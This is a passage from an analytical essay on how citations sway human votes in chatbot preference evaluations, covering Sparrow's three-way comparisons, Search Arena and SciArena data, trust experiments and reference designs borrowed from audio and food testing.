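Picking the cited answer by default isn't a terrible way to choose if cited answers are more often correct. In the fact check by Glaese and colleagues, Sparrow was accurate 82% of the time and the model that never searched 63%. Suppose those rates applied to answers with and without evidence, and that errors in the two were independent. Only the cited answer would be true in 30% of pairs, and only the uncited one in 11%. Picking the cited answer without reading it would then be right in about 73% of the pairs where exactly one answer was true. These assumptions are generous, since not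 all of Sparrow's answers had evidence and Sparrow also had extra training.

The rule of thumb becomes less reliable once developers train chatbots on such votes, because a chatbot can attach a citation more easily than it can get a fact right.

*The Construction of Preference* argues that people often form their preferences while answering a question, instead of recalling ones they already had. A rater may have no view about the value of citations until they see two answers. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the rater's choice responds to the content of the answers and quotations, which an experiment can test, than to treat a considered preference as a true opinion hidden by the default, since the rater may not have had one.

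### Telling the two apart

The most direct test is to move the evidence. Researchers could show some raters the original spacewalk pair, and show others the same two answers with the Gagarin quotation attached to the correct one. A further group could see the correct answer with a relevant quotation about Leonov. The table gives the expected votes of three kinds of rater, none of whom knows the date or looks it up:

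| Evidence shown | Picks any evidence | Avoids any evidence | Reads the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gagarin page with the wrong answer | Wrong answer | Right answer | Roughly a guess |
| Gagarin page with the right answer | Right answer | Wrong answer | Roughly a guess |
| Leonov page with the right answer | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |

The first two rows show a default because the votes follow a quotation that supports neither answer. The last two show whether the quotation's content matters, since only the rater who reads it responds to the change from Gagarin to Leonov. A real rater might also make a considered judgement against an answer with an irrelevant quotation, taking it as a sign of a careless chatbot.

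Swapping also gives a rough estimate of how common defaults are. In the earlier example, where 30% of votes were defaults in favour of evidence, A won 58% of the votes when only its answers had evidence. If only its opponent's answers had evidence, A would win 0.7 × 40% = 28%. The gap of 30 percentage points equals the share of default votes.

This subtraction works only if the quotations don't affect careful raters. Useful quotations would affect them, and the gap would then mix defaults with considered preferences, so the irrelevant quotation is the better test. The gap also measures only the difference between the two kinds of default. With 15% in each direction, A would win 43% of the votes before and after the swap, and the gap would be zero even though both defaults were present. To detect them, researchers need several votes from each rater, on different questions so that nobody recognises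 a swapped pair. They can then see whether some raters consistently choose the answer with evidence and others consistently avoid it.

Reading time is a different kind of check. *The Construction of Preference* describes a 1989 study in which David Schkade and Eric Johnson used software to record how long people looked at the odds and prizes of bets. People whose choices and prices conflicted spent a larger share of their time on the prizes when pricing bets than when choosing between them. That share differed little for people who were consistent. A similar tool could hide each quotation until the rater moves the mouse over it and record how long it stays open.

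Voting time alone cannot show whether a rater chose the answer with evidence by default, because an expert on the subject would also vote quickly, and a slow rater may have taken a break rather than read carefully. The best evidence would come from combining the tests. If a rater's vote changes when irrelevant quotations are moved from one answer to the other, and the rater hardly ever opens the quotations, it is hard to explain those votes as anything but defaults.

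## What recorded votes show about citations

Most recorded votes on answers with citations come from sites like Arena, where each model cites whatever sources its search found, rather than from experiments that move a quotation from one answer to the other. Analysts then check whether answers with more citations win more often than the models' strengths would predict.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed votes from a section of the Chatbot Arena site where every model could search the web. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, 11,650 people held about 24,000 conversations there and cast 12,652 votes. Only a fifth of the prompts were requests for a simple fact, and the rest were for things like analysis, recommendations or advice. When three experts judged 100 of the answer pairs, they agreed with the voter 68% of the time, leaving out ties. Random choice would give 50%,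 so the votes are noisy but informative.

### The effect of more citations

Miroyan and colleagues added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in citations between the two answers. In logarithms, the formula becomes:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = \log \frac{s_A}{s_B} + \gamma z$$

Here $z$ is the number of citations in A's answer minus the number in B's, on a normalised scale. Software estimates the coefficient $\gamma$ and the strengths from the votes. If $\gamma$ were zero, counting citations wouldn't help to predict which answer wins.

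Miroyan and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ at 0.209, so a one-unit lead in citations multiplies an answer's odds of winning by $e^{0.209}$, or about 1.23. Analysts rescale such differences so that they can compare features like citations and words, and a unit is usually one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary gap between two answers. Between equally strong models, an answer with a one-unit lead in citations would win about 55% of the time, and one with a two-unit lead would win about 60%. The coefficient for length was 0.334, so an answer with a one-unit lead in length would win about 58% of the time.

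Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, put answer length and number of citations into one formula using the same votes, and each predicted winning even with the other included. Longer answers have room for more citations, so the citation effect could otherwise have been just length bias.

The formula includes the models' strengths, so the result also can't be due only to good models citing a lot. But a model's answers vary in quality from one question to the next. A search that finds ten useful pages gives the model more to cite and more to say, and voters may be rewarding what it says. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational and note that accuracy and coverage may correlate with the number of citations.

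The results by prompt type fit this explanation fairly well. The citation coefficient was largest for prompts that asked for analysis, where reading widely should improve the answer, and was not significant for prompts that asked for practical guidance, such as help with installing software. Someone who always picked the answer with more citations would do so for both types of prompt.

The kind of source mattered less than the number cited. Citing technical sites, community blogs and social media was associated with slightly more wins (coefficients of 0.06 to 0.07), and citing Wikipedia with slightly fewer (−0.07). Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad, or out of date for questions about recent events. This result could arise even if voters never looked at the links, since an answer about last night's match that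 relies on an encyclopedia would probably be poor.

### Citations that don't support the answer

If voters reward only good answers, citations that don't support the text shouldn't help an answer win votes. Miroyan and colleagues tested this on about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight types of prompt. A language model split each answer into claims, matched each claim with its citation, and used the text of the cited page to label the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim.

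The coefficient was nearly the same for supporting citations (0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence voters.

This is the most worrying result in the voting data, but the sample is small compared with the full set of votes. Answers that make more claims also tend to have more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect the amount of content.

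Many of the irrelevant citations were also hard to spot. Some led to pages on a related topic, and others to pages whose content differed slightly from the claim. A voter could read both answers carefully and still be misled by a link to a sensible-looking page. Such a voter failed to check a source but did not choose by default.

### Votes from researchers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar platform, *SciArena*, for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. Their initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed papers and an hour of training. The platform gave both models the same 30 passages from papers, and another model removed formatting from the answers and made the citation style uniform.

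Zhao and colleagues collected over 20,000 votes. A second researcher from a similar field judged 400 of the pairs and agreed with the original choice 82% of the time. When researchers judged their own pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues added citations to the Bradley–Terry formula in the same way. The table shows the coefficients from both platforms. The number in brackets is how often an answer with a one-unit lead in that feature would beat an answer from an equally strong model.

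| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |
| More text | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

The number of citations had little effect on the researchers' votes. In a sample of 3,000 votes, a citation that didn't support the answer counted against it about as much as a supporting one counted in its favor. Default choices can't produce this pattern, because they don't depend on what a source says. So at least some of the researchers' votes must have depended on the content of the sources or on something correlated with it. A model that misreads its sources probably also writes worse answers, and an expert could notice the mistakes without opening the papers.

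### Repeated citations and new sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They kept only votes with a winner where both answers had at least one citation. They used a mixed-effects regression, which resembles the extended Bradley–Terry formula but lets the effect of a feature vary by subject, question type and pair of models. The regression also adjusts for each answer's length and for how much of its content the other answer lacks.

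Besides counting citations, Hou and colleagues measured their diversity with a formula for entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer with eight citations to a single paper has a diversity of 0. If four citations go to one paper and four to another, the diversity is 1, and if all eight go to different papers, it is 3.

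A rise of one standard deviation in diversity, relative to the other answer, was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5). The same rise in the number of citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance (1.8 to 5.3). The evidence for the citation effect is fairly strong, but the interval for diversity only just excludes zero.

The regression estimates the effect of extra citations with diversity held constant, so the extra citations are largely repeats of sources the answer already cites. Their negative effect therefore doesn't mean that researchers dislike evidence. Citing new papers increases both the number of citations and their diversity, and the gain from diversity offsets some of the loss from extra citations. This may be why Zhao and colleagues, who didn't separate the two, found an effect close to zero.

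Hou and colleagues found effects in the same directions in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset in which annotators with PhD-level training compared answers from two models. Across 169 pairs, diversity added 11.7 points and the number of citations subtracted 6.5, though the interval for that reduction runs from almost nothing to 13 points. The annotators also took 10.1 points off answers whose citations didn't match the reference list at the end, a fault readers can see without opening any source. Length added 21.4 points in ResearchQA but had no clear effect in the SciArena votes, so even expert raters' habits differ a lot between datasets.

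### When both answers cite news

Yang reanalyzed the Search Arena votes to see whether people cared which news outlets an answer cited. He kept the 1,534 comparisons that had a winner and in which both answers cited at least one news source. Neither the outlets' political leaning nor their quality significantly affected votes. The number of citations, which had mattered in the full dataset, was no longer significant, although length still was.

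Voters may check whether each answer has respectable-looking sources and, if both do, ignore how many each cites. Yang suggests that people may not look closely at which sources an answer cites, as long as it cites some.

The result only weakly supports this, because an effect can lose significance in a smaller sample without disappearing. With about an eighth of the votes, the margin of error would be two to three times as wide, and an effect of the original size could easily go undetected. Comparisons where both answers cite news also involve different questions from the rest. Most answers in the full dataset already had several citations, yet the number of citations still mattered there.

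### Why the platforms disagree

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the gap between Search Arena and SciArena. A researcher who knows the literature can tell when an answer misdescribes a paper, while a visitor asking about an unfamiliar subject has little besides the links to judge the answer by. SciArena's researchers also had training, and other researchers checked their votes.

The number of citations is also a better sign of search quality on Search Arena than on SciArena. Each system on Search Arena ran its own search, so an answer with more citations often came from a more thorough search. Perplexity's Sonar Pro model won 63.9% of its comparisons when it took in more search results and 57.6% when it took in fewer. On SciArena, both models worked from the same 30 passages, so extra citations were not evidence of a better search. Voters on SciArena might therefore give citations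 less weight, even if they were as careful as voters on Search Arena.

This doesn't explain why irrelevant citations helped on one platform and hurt on the other. Some of that difference could come from how the citations were labelled. Miroyan and colleagues compared single claims with whole web pages and labelled irrelevant and contradicting citations separately. Zhao and colleagues used a different model to compare passages from papers with what the answer said about them, and put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one group. The same citation might count as supporting under one method and irrelevant under the other.

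Expertise probably accounts for much of the difference, since labelling alone seems unlikely to change the sign. But the two datasets also differ in subject and search system, so researchers would have to show the same answers to both kinds of voter to isolate the effect of expertise.

Sparrow's raters had degrees but were mostly not experts on the questions they judged, so they fall somewhere between the two groups. Neither set of coefficients applies to them directly.

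### Some citations or none

Nearly all of these votes were between an answer with more citations and one with fewer, whereas the original worry was about pairs in which only one answer had any evidence. Hou and colleagues excluded such pairs from the start, and answers on Search Arena typically had around six citations. A rater might not care whether an answer has five citations or eight but still always prefer one with some to one with none.

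The closest test in the voting data used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. Miroyan and colleagues compared the two versions on the ordinary chat platform and hid the search version's citations so that they wouldn't bias the vote. On the search platform, they also compared the version without search with models that could search and cite.

| Platform | Search wins | No-search wins | Ties | Search share of decisive votes |
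|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, citations hidden | 143 | 156 | 245 | 48% |
| Search platform | 126 | 90 | 99 | 58% |

The difference on the ordinary platform could easily be due to chance, but the difference on the search platform probably isn't. Subtracting 48 from 58 doesn't give the value of visible citations, because the tests differ in other ways too.

People asked for current facts more often on the search platform (61% of sampled prompts) than on the ordinary one (25%), and search helps with such questions whether or not the reader sees a citation. The ordinary platform also compared Gemini with and without search, so the ability to search was the only difference between the models. On the search platform, the version without search faced models of very different strengths from several companies. People who choose a search tool also expect current information and may mark down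 an answer that lacks it.

A comparison within the search platform avoids some of these problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search won about 67% of its comparisons there, while the version without search won 42% of its decisive comparisons against a roughly similar set of opponents. But the version without search lacked both web information and citations, so the votes don't separate their effects. The information clearly had some effect, because voters on the ordinary platform who asked simple factual questions preferred the search version even though they couldn't see its citations.

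At most 40% of the 315 votes on the search platform can have gone to an answer just for its citations, because only 40% went to the answer from a search model. This assumes that the search models' answers showed citations and the other answers didn't. Another 31% of the votes were ties, which no one would have chosen if they always picked or always avoided the answer with citations.

The true share could be far lower. If careful voters split evenly between the two answers, default choices for citations would need to be only a sixth of the decisive votes to produce the 58%. If careful voters preferred the search models' answers for their content, there may have been no default choices.

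### Experiments that add or remove citations

Researchers can separate the effect of citations from the quality of the answer by changing the citations and leaving the text alone. Most experiments of this kind measure how citations affect people's trust in a single answer, so they don't show how a rater would choose between two answers.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. For some people the citations were top search results for the answer, and for others they were random links taken from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and people had to hover over a number to see the web address.

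People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. This is consistent with the presence of citations mattering more than their number, although a study of 303 people could miss a modest difference. The statistical analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

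Ding and colleagues report that even random citations made people trust answers more, though not as much as real ones did. A random citation looked just like a real one until someone checked it, so the difference presumably came from the people who checked. People checked citations in only 10% of the answers that had them, though 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once. When people had checked a random citation, they gave the answer an average rating of 7.55, no better than the 7.73 for answers without citations, so checking seems to remove the benefit of a random citation.

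Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. They showed people answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, mostly about public policy. Some saw the answers with references and others saw the same text without them. References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid or invented references did so as much as valid ones.

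The effect was larger for people without a college degree and for those who had never worked in technology. This supports the idea that expertise explains some of the gap between SciArena and Search Arena, though having a degree doesn't make someone an expert on the question.

The effect also varied a lot by topic. References significantly increased trust for three of the nine questions, those about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and whether AI will replace jobs. They had no significant effect for the other six, including those about vaccines and climate change. People may already have had firm views on some of these topics.

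Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked people which of two Wikipedia sentences should have a citation, and they favored medical sentences over every other category. Yet Li and Aral found that references did not clearly increase trust on vaccine or healthcare topics. People may want a citation for a medical claim even if it doesn't make them trust the claim more.

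In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), He and Liu found much less effect on opinions. They had 394 people use a chatbot to research and write a short essay on a disputed topic, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. One group saw no sources, and four groups saw them in different layouts. Of 48 estimated effects on ratings such as credibility, satisfaction and usefulness, only four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

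With about 80 people per group, He and Liu could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their analysis also adjusted for how often people hovered over and clicked on sources. Showing sources causes this behavior, so adjusting for it may have removed part of the effect they were looking for. Still, people who spend a quarter of an hour working with a chatbot have more to judge it by than someone reading a single answer, so citations may matter less to them. They also clicked on fewer than one source per session on average in every layout.

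Hou and colleagues changed citations and recorded choices between two answers, but their judges were four language models. In each ResearchQA pair, they altered one answer's reference list and left its text alone. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the models 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer that answer. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. The models had no access to the sources, so they could react only to how the references looked. Developers who replace human raters with such models may therefore still get superficial judgements about evidence.

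Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, studied a situation closer to that of a human rater. People first chose the more trustworthy of two answers, then saw explanations that could change their view. Showing the sources had the strongest positive effect on trust, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources when the question was subjective. If raters behave the same way, evidence should sway their votes most on factual questions, where good sources ought to count most. Such questions made up most of the Sparrow evaluation.

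## What a third answer changes

The voting data don't show how often raters choose by default, so the effect of a third answer is easiest to see in an invented example. The example uses Sparrow's three-way comparison, with an evaluated model E that may search, a reference model A that always shows evidence and a reference model N that never does. All three write equally good answers.

Suppose a share $d$ of raters choose by evidence alone. Of these, a share $q$ favour evidence and the rest avoid it. (In the earlier formula for a pair, $q$ stood for the preferences of careful raters.) If two answers suit such a rater equally well, the rater picks one at random. The remaining raters read everything carefully, but they also pick at random because the answers are equally good.

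As an illustration, if $d = 0.4$ and $q = 0.75$, default choices in favour of evidence make up 30% of votes, default choices against it 10%, and careful choices 60%.

### Counting the votes

Suppose E cites a source. In a pair with N, E gets all of the 30% of votes that go to evidence by default and half of the 60% that are cast carefully, for a total of 60%. If A is added and also cites a source, E and A split the 30% evenly, and the careful votes divide equally among the three answers. E and A each get 15% + 20% = 35%, and N gets 10% + 20% = 30%.

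If E doesn't cite, the pair to worry about is E against A. E gets the 10% that avoids evidence and half of the careful votes, for a total of 40%. When all three answers are shown, E and N split the 10% and each gets 25% in total, while A gets 50%.

In the table, the first number in each sum is default choices and the second is careful ones.

| Answers on the screen | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|
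| E cites, pair | 30 + 30 = 60% | not shown | 10 + 30 = 40% |
| E cites, three answers | 15 + 20 = 35% | 15 + 20 = 35% | 10 + 20 = 30% |
| E doesn't cite, pair | 10 + 30 = 40% | 30 + 30 = 60% | not shown |
| E doesn't cite, three answers | 5 + 20 = 25% | 30 + 20 = 50% | 5 + 20 = 25% |

E's fair share is 50% in a pair and 33% among three. Adding a third answer cuts the error from 10 percentage points to less than 2 when E cites, but only to 8 when E doesn't. In the second case, the error grows as a proportion of E's fair share, from a fifth (40% instead of 50%) to a quarter (25% instead of 33%).

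The improvement when E cites doesn't come from better judgement. Just as many raters ignore the content of the answers as before, but A now takes half of the votes that E used to get for its evidence. The size of the improvement also depends on $q$. Among three answers, E's preference rate is:

$$P(E) = \frac{dq}{2} + \frac{1-d}{3} \quad \text{if E cites}$$

$$P(E) = \frac{d(1-q)}{2} + \frac{1-d}{3} \quad \text{if E doesn't cite}$$

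If $q$ is 2/3, E gets exactly a third of the votes when it cites. The example's $q$ of 0.75 happens to be close to 2/3. If every default choice favoured evidence, E would get 40% of the votes when it cited and 20% when it didn't.

If half of the default choices went each way, they would cancel out in a pair and leave E with its fair 50%. Among three answers, E would get only 30% whether it cited or not, because it would always share its side's default votes with one reference model, while the other reference model would have a side to itself. The third answer would therefore create a bias that the pair didn't have.

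### Answers that match in evidence

The comparison between E and the answer it matches stays fair. E and A get equal votes whenever E cites, and E and N get equal votes whenever it doesn't, because a rater who chooses by evidence alone has no reason to prefer either answer in a matched pair. An analyst can therefore set aside the votes for the unmatched answer and count how often E beat its match. Equally good models should each win half of the remaining votes, whatever $d$ and $q$ are.

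Default choices still shrink E's lead in this comparison when E is better. Suppose E cites sources, and careful raters pick it twice as often as either reference model, giving E 30% of all votes and A and N 15% each. Adding the default choices brings E to 45%, A to 30% and N to 25%, so E beats A by three to two instead of two to one. E would keep its full lead if raters who wanted evidence read both answers with citations before choosing between them.

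E's overall preference rate, the main result Glaese and colleagues report, has no such protection. In the example, a model that never cites gets 25%, while an equally good model that always cites gets 35%.

Glaese and colleagues found that versions of Sparrow cited evidence at different rates. On turns where raters wanted evidence, Chinchilla with only a written prompt supplied it 70% of the time when it could choose whether to search. A version trained on raters' preferred answers that also picked the best of eight candidates supplied it 91% of the time. In the example, equally good models that cited evidence at these two rates would get 32% and 34%.

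That gap is small, but adding a third answer doesn't reduce it. Compared only with N, a model gets 50% if it never cites and 60% if it always does. Compared only with A, it gets 40% and 50%. Always citing gains the model 10 points in either pair and also among three answers, and in general the gain is $d(q - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Developers who tuned a chatbot to win three-way comparisons would have as much reason to make it cite everything as developers who used pairs.

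Counting only matched answers removes this incentive. But E and its match either both searched or both didn't, so the votes between them can't measure how well E chooses when to search, which is part of what makes such a chatbot good.

### Two answers with evidence and two without

Most of Sparrow's training comparisons had two answers with evidence and two without, so no answer was the odd one out and evidence alone couldn't single out a winner. But the default choices still favour the answers with evidence. With the same $d$ and $q$, each answer with evidence gets 15% + 15% = 30% of the votes and each answer without gets 5% + 15% = 20%. Together, the two answers with evidence get 60%, the same share as one gets in a pair.

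A reward model trained on these votes would also learn the preference for evidence. Voters choose a cited answer over an equally good uncited one at odds of three to two, so the model would add about 0.4 (the natural logarithm of 1.5) to the score of any answer with evidence.

With three answers, this bonus would depend on the other answers shown. It would be about 0.15 if two of the three answers had evidence and 0.69 if only one did. With an even number of answers, the bonus is at least consistent, so it might be easier to estimate and correct.

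### Two pairs instead of three answers

Researchers could also compare E with A and E with N separately for every question. In one of the pairs, both answers cite evidence or neither does, and E gets its fair 50%. In the other, E gets 60% when it cites and 40% when it doesn't. E therefore averages 55% when it cites and 45% when it doesn't, so a model that always cites still scores 10 points higher than one that never does.

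The advantage of separate pairs is that an analyst can drop the mismatched pair without losing any votes from the other. When raters choose among three answers, only 70% of the votes go to E or its match if E cites, and only 50% if it doesn't. Raters must read 300 answers to cast 100 three-way votes, and if E cites, 70 of those votes help to compare E with A. With matched pairs, they cast 100 such votes after reading 200 answers.

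Pairwise comparisons also record more about the losing answers. If a rater picks A from three answers, the vote doesn't show whether the rater preferred E to N, which two pairwise comparisons would have shown.

In a conversation, comparing three answers at once is more practical than comparing two pairs. The rater reads the earlier turns once, reads three answers instead of four, and picks a single winner from which the conversation can continue. With two pairs, the rater might pick E in one and N in the other, and the researchers would need another rule for choosing which answer to continue from. A rater who saw both pairs would also read E's answer twice and might repeat the first verdict.

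The matched pair is the more efficient way to measure answer quality fairly. The case for three answers is stronger if seeing them together makes raters more careful.

### Whether raters read more

The calculations so far have kept $d$ at 0.4. If a third answer halved it to 0.2, E would get 34% when it cited and 29% when it didn't, so the gain from always citing would fall to 5 points. The third answer can weaken the incentive to cite only by reducing $d$, because sharing out the default votes doesn't change that incentive.

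A third answer could plausibly make some raters look beyond citations. If two of the answers cite sources, a rater who follows the rule "pick the one with a source" still has two candidates and needs another way to choose. In the example, when E cites a source, only the 10% of raters who avoid evidence can vote without looking further. But when E doesn't cite one, the 30% who favour evidence can pick A as quickly as they could in a pair. Raters left with two candidates may also use another shortcut, such as picking the longer answer.

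People may even reject an answer because it differs from the other two. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, gave 256 consumers sets of three orange juices, two of them identical and the third hard to tell apart from the others. In every three-sample design tested, preferences were biased against the juice that differed most from the other two.

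A similar habit among chatbot raters would help E, because one reference model always matches E in evidence. E would get half of the votes cast out of this habit instead of a third. But two cited answers are much less alike than two cups of the same juice, so the habit may not carry over.

There is little evidence that a third answer makes people read more, and it is mostly indirect. The evidence on how people read pairs is better. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 paid annotators compared 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers on a screen that blurred all the text except where they pointed the mouse. They often decided before they finished reading. On average, they skipped 21.7 words of the answer they rejected and 15.6 words of the one they chose.

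Yet these annotators uncovered less than a tenth of the words in only 1.9% of trials, so they rarely voted without reading anything. Skimming also had no visible effect on agreement, because annotators who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed. However, the blur would also have hidden quotations, which raters on an ordinary screen can spot at a glance, so the share of default choices there could be much higher than 1.9%.

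De Langis and colleagues suggest asking annotators questions about the later part of each answer to make them finish reading. This method doesn't require a third answer.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams and mouse movements to follow 59 crowd workers as they read chatbot answers, either singly or in pairs. The workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer, and some barely read the answers. Workers shown a single answer tended to finish early and reread it. This hints that each extra answer leaves less attention for the others, the opposite of what Sparrow's developers hoped.

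The closest test of a third option comes from politics. In *Using Eye-Tracking to Understand Decision-Making in Conjoint Experiments*, Jenke, Bansak and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of 122 people as they chose between invented candidates for US president. Each candidate appeared as a column of facts, such as age, party and position on gun control. Each person made 120 choices, half between two candidates and half among three.

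With three candidates, people looked at more facts in total but at a smaller share of those on the screen. They also more often read down one candidate's column instead of comparing the candidates one fact at a time. This is mildly encouraging for three-way comparisons, because raters who go through one answer at a time can form an overall impression of each, whereas comparing feature by feature may lead them to stop at the first difference, such as a quotation.

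But Jenke and colleagues also found that people's choices stayed fairly stable. The facts that most influenced choices between two candidates had about as much influence with three. If the presence of evidence is that influential for some raters, a third answer probably wouldn't weaken its influence much. Reading three chatbot answers is also far more work than scanning a table of short facts, so raters might skip even more.

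The number of errors translators mark is a rough check on how carefully they read. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found that professional translators marked 1.9 errors per passage with one translation on the screen, 1.3 with two and 1.5 with three.

None of these experiments had a quotation beside one answer and not another, so they can't show how much $d$ would fall. On balance, they give little reason to expect a large drop from the third answer alone.

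### References that cannot win

A and N are reference models, but raters can vote for them just as they can for E. Researchers who test sound and food often add an item that isn't competing. A labelled reference gives people a standard for judging the other items, while a hidden reference lets researchers check whether those judgements are reliable.

A listening test from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, uses both kinds of comparison. *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) describes how to test for flaws that are very hard to hear. The listener switches freely between three recordings, knowing that the first is the original. The other two, in random order, are the original again and a version that has gone through the equipment under test. The listener grades both against the first, from 5 (no perceptible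 flaw) to 1 (very annoying).

The first recording is the labelled reference, and the hidden reference is an unlabelled copy of it. A listener who marks down the copy as often as the processed version can't hear the difference, and an analyst can leave out their grades.

Raters can't vote for a labelled reference, so it doesn't change how the default choices divide. If A's answer appeared only as a labelled reference beside E and N, E would still get 60% when it cited, unless the reference made raters read more carefully. An expert's answer might do that. In the spacewalk example, a reference that named Leonov would show raters the error in the answer about Gagarin.

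People may favour whatever resembles the reference. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) reports this bias in a survey of 89 listeners who had rated computer-generated speech beside a recording of a human voice, though 18% had preferred a system that departed from the reference and 11% had rated overall quality alone. If a reference answer for a chatbot test included a quotation, raters might favour answers with quotations because they looked like the reference.

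Food researchers have measured the same tendency in duo-trio tests, which check whether people can taste a difference. A taster tries a labelled reference, then two more samples, and says which of the two matches the reference. According to *Higher performance of constant-reference duo-trio test incorporating affective reference framing* (2014), consumers told products apart better in duo-trio tests than when they had to pick the odd one out of three samples, at least over the first two rounds.

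Adding a third sample as a reference makes a comparison a worse way to find out what people like. In *Duo‐Trio Difference‐Preference Test with Two Replications*, Kim and Lee (2015) asked 208 consumers of fermented milk which of two samples matched a reference and which they preferred. In the first test, people tended to prefer the sample they had matched to the reference. The researchers then repeated the test with the other product as the reference, and if someone's preference changed, they counted it as no preference.

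Chatbot researchers could use this remedy by showing the reference answer once with its quotation and once without, then discounting any vote that changed. This would remove the effect of an answer's resemblance to the reference, but it would still count the votes of a rater who always picked the cited answer.

Hidden references are more useful for finding unreliable raters. In ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), which audio engineers call MUSHRA, listeners score several versions of a short clip out of 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and at least two that the researchers deliberately muffled. ITU advises leaving out anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of clips, or who scores the better of the two muffled versions above 90 on more than 15% of clips.

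The off-topic answers that Huang and colleagues planted in their chatbot comparisons served a similar purpose, but detecting default choices would require planting answers with irrelevant quotations.

A hidden check can also reveal a fault in the test itself. Food researchers sometimes give people two identical samples, called a placebo pair, and ask which they prefer. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) describes such a test with more than 2,000 consumers. When the samples were identical potato chips and the form had one "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it. With two or three such options, the share choosing one of them rose to as much as 60%. When most people fail a check like this, excluding them doesn't solve the problem, because the form itself evidently leads them to choose.

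Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, gave people a pair of different products and, as a baseline, a placebo pair of identical products. Most people reported a preference within the placebo pair, so a similar result for the real pair would have been weak evidence that people liked one product more.

For chatbots, researchers could show the same answer twice, with an irrelevant quotation attached to one copy. Some raters would choose one copy over the other even if neither had a quotation, so the baseline would be two identical answers without quotations. If adding the quotation changed its copy's share of the votes, the difference couldn't come from the text of the answers.

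The baseline needs a lot of data. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) shows that a test which treats the usual rate of preferences between identical samples as known raises too many false alarms unless that rate comes from a very large sample. A few dozen placebo pairs at the start of a chatbot study would therefore be a poor baseline if the researchers treated the result as exact.

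## Vote splitting and other distortions that a third answer brings

A third answer can change how votes divide between the other two even if no rater chooses by default. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this effect because it relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which adding an answer never changes the odds between the others.

### Converting between two answers and three

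IIA is convenient because it lets researchers convert pairwise rates into three-way rates. Suppose the evaluated model wins 60% of its pairwise comparisons against each of two equally good reference models. Its odds against each are 1.5 to 1, so it has strength 1.5 if each reference model has strength 1. Its three-way preference rate should be:

$$P = \frac{1.5}{1.5 + 1 + 1} = \frac{1.5}{3.5} = 43\%$$

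A model that wins a share $w$ of its pairwise comparisons against each of two equally strong reference models should win $w/(2-w)$ of its three-way comparisons against both.

| Pairwise rate against each reference model | Three-way rate under IIA |
|---|---|
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 43% |
| 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% |

A three-way rate below 50% therefore needn't mean that a model is losing. Against two equally strong reference models, it has to win two thirds of its pairwise comparisons to win half of its three-way comparisons. The conversion also works when the reference models differ in strength. A model that beats one of them 75% of the time and the other 60% of the time is three times as strong as the first and 1.5 times as strong as the second, which again gives a three-way rate of 50%.

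Without IIA, the pairwise win rates constrain the three-way win rate much less. Suppose each rater has a fixed ranking of the three answers, and the evaluated model again wins 60% of its pairs against each reference model. If the same 60% of raters prefer it to both, it wins 60% of three-way comparisons. But suppose instead that 40% of raters rank one reference model first and the evaluated model second, another 40% rank the other reference model first and the evaluated model second, and the remaining 20% rank the evaluated model first. It still wins 60% of its pairs against each, but only 20% of three-way comparisons, well below the chance level of 33%.

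The true three-way rate could be anywhere between 20% and 60%, and assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) gives 43%. Converting the three-way rates in the Sparrow paper into pairwise ones also requires an assumption about how raters' preferences are related.

### Similar answers share their supporters
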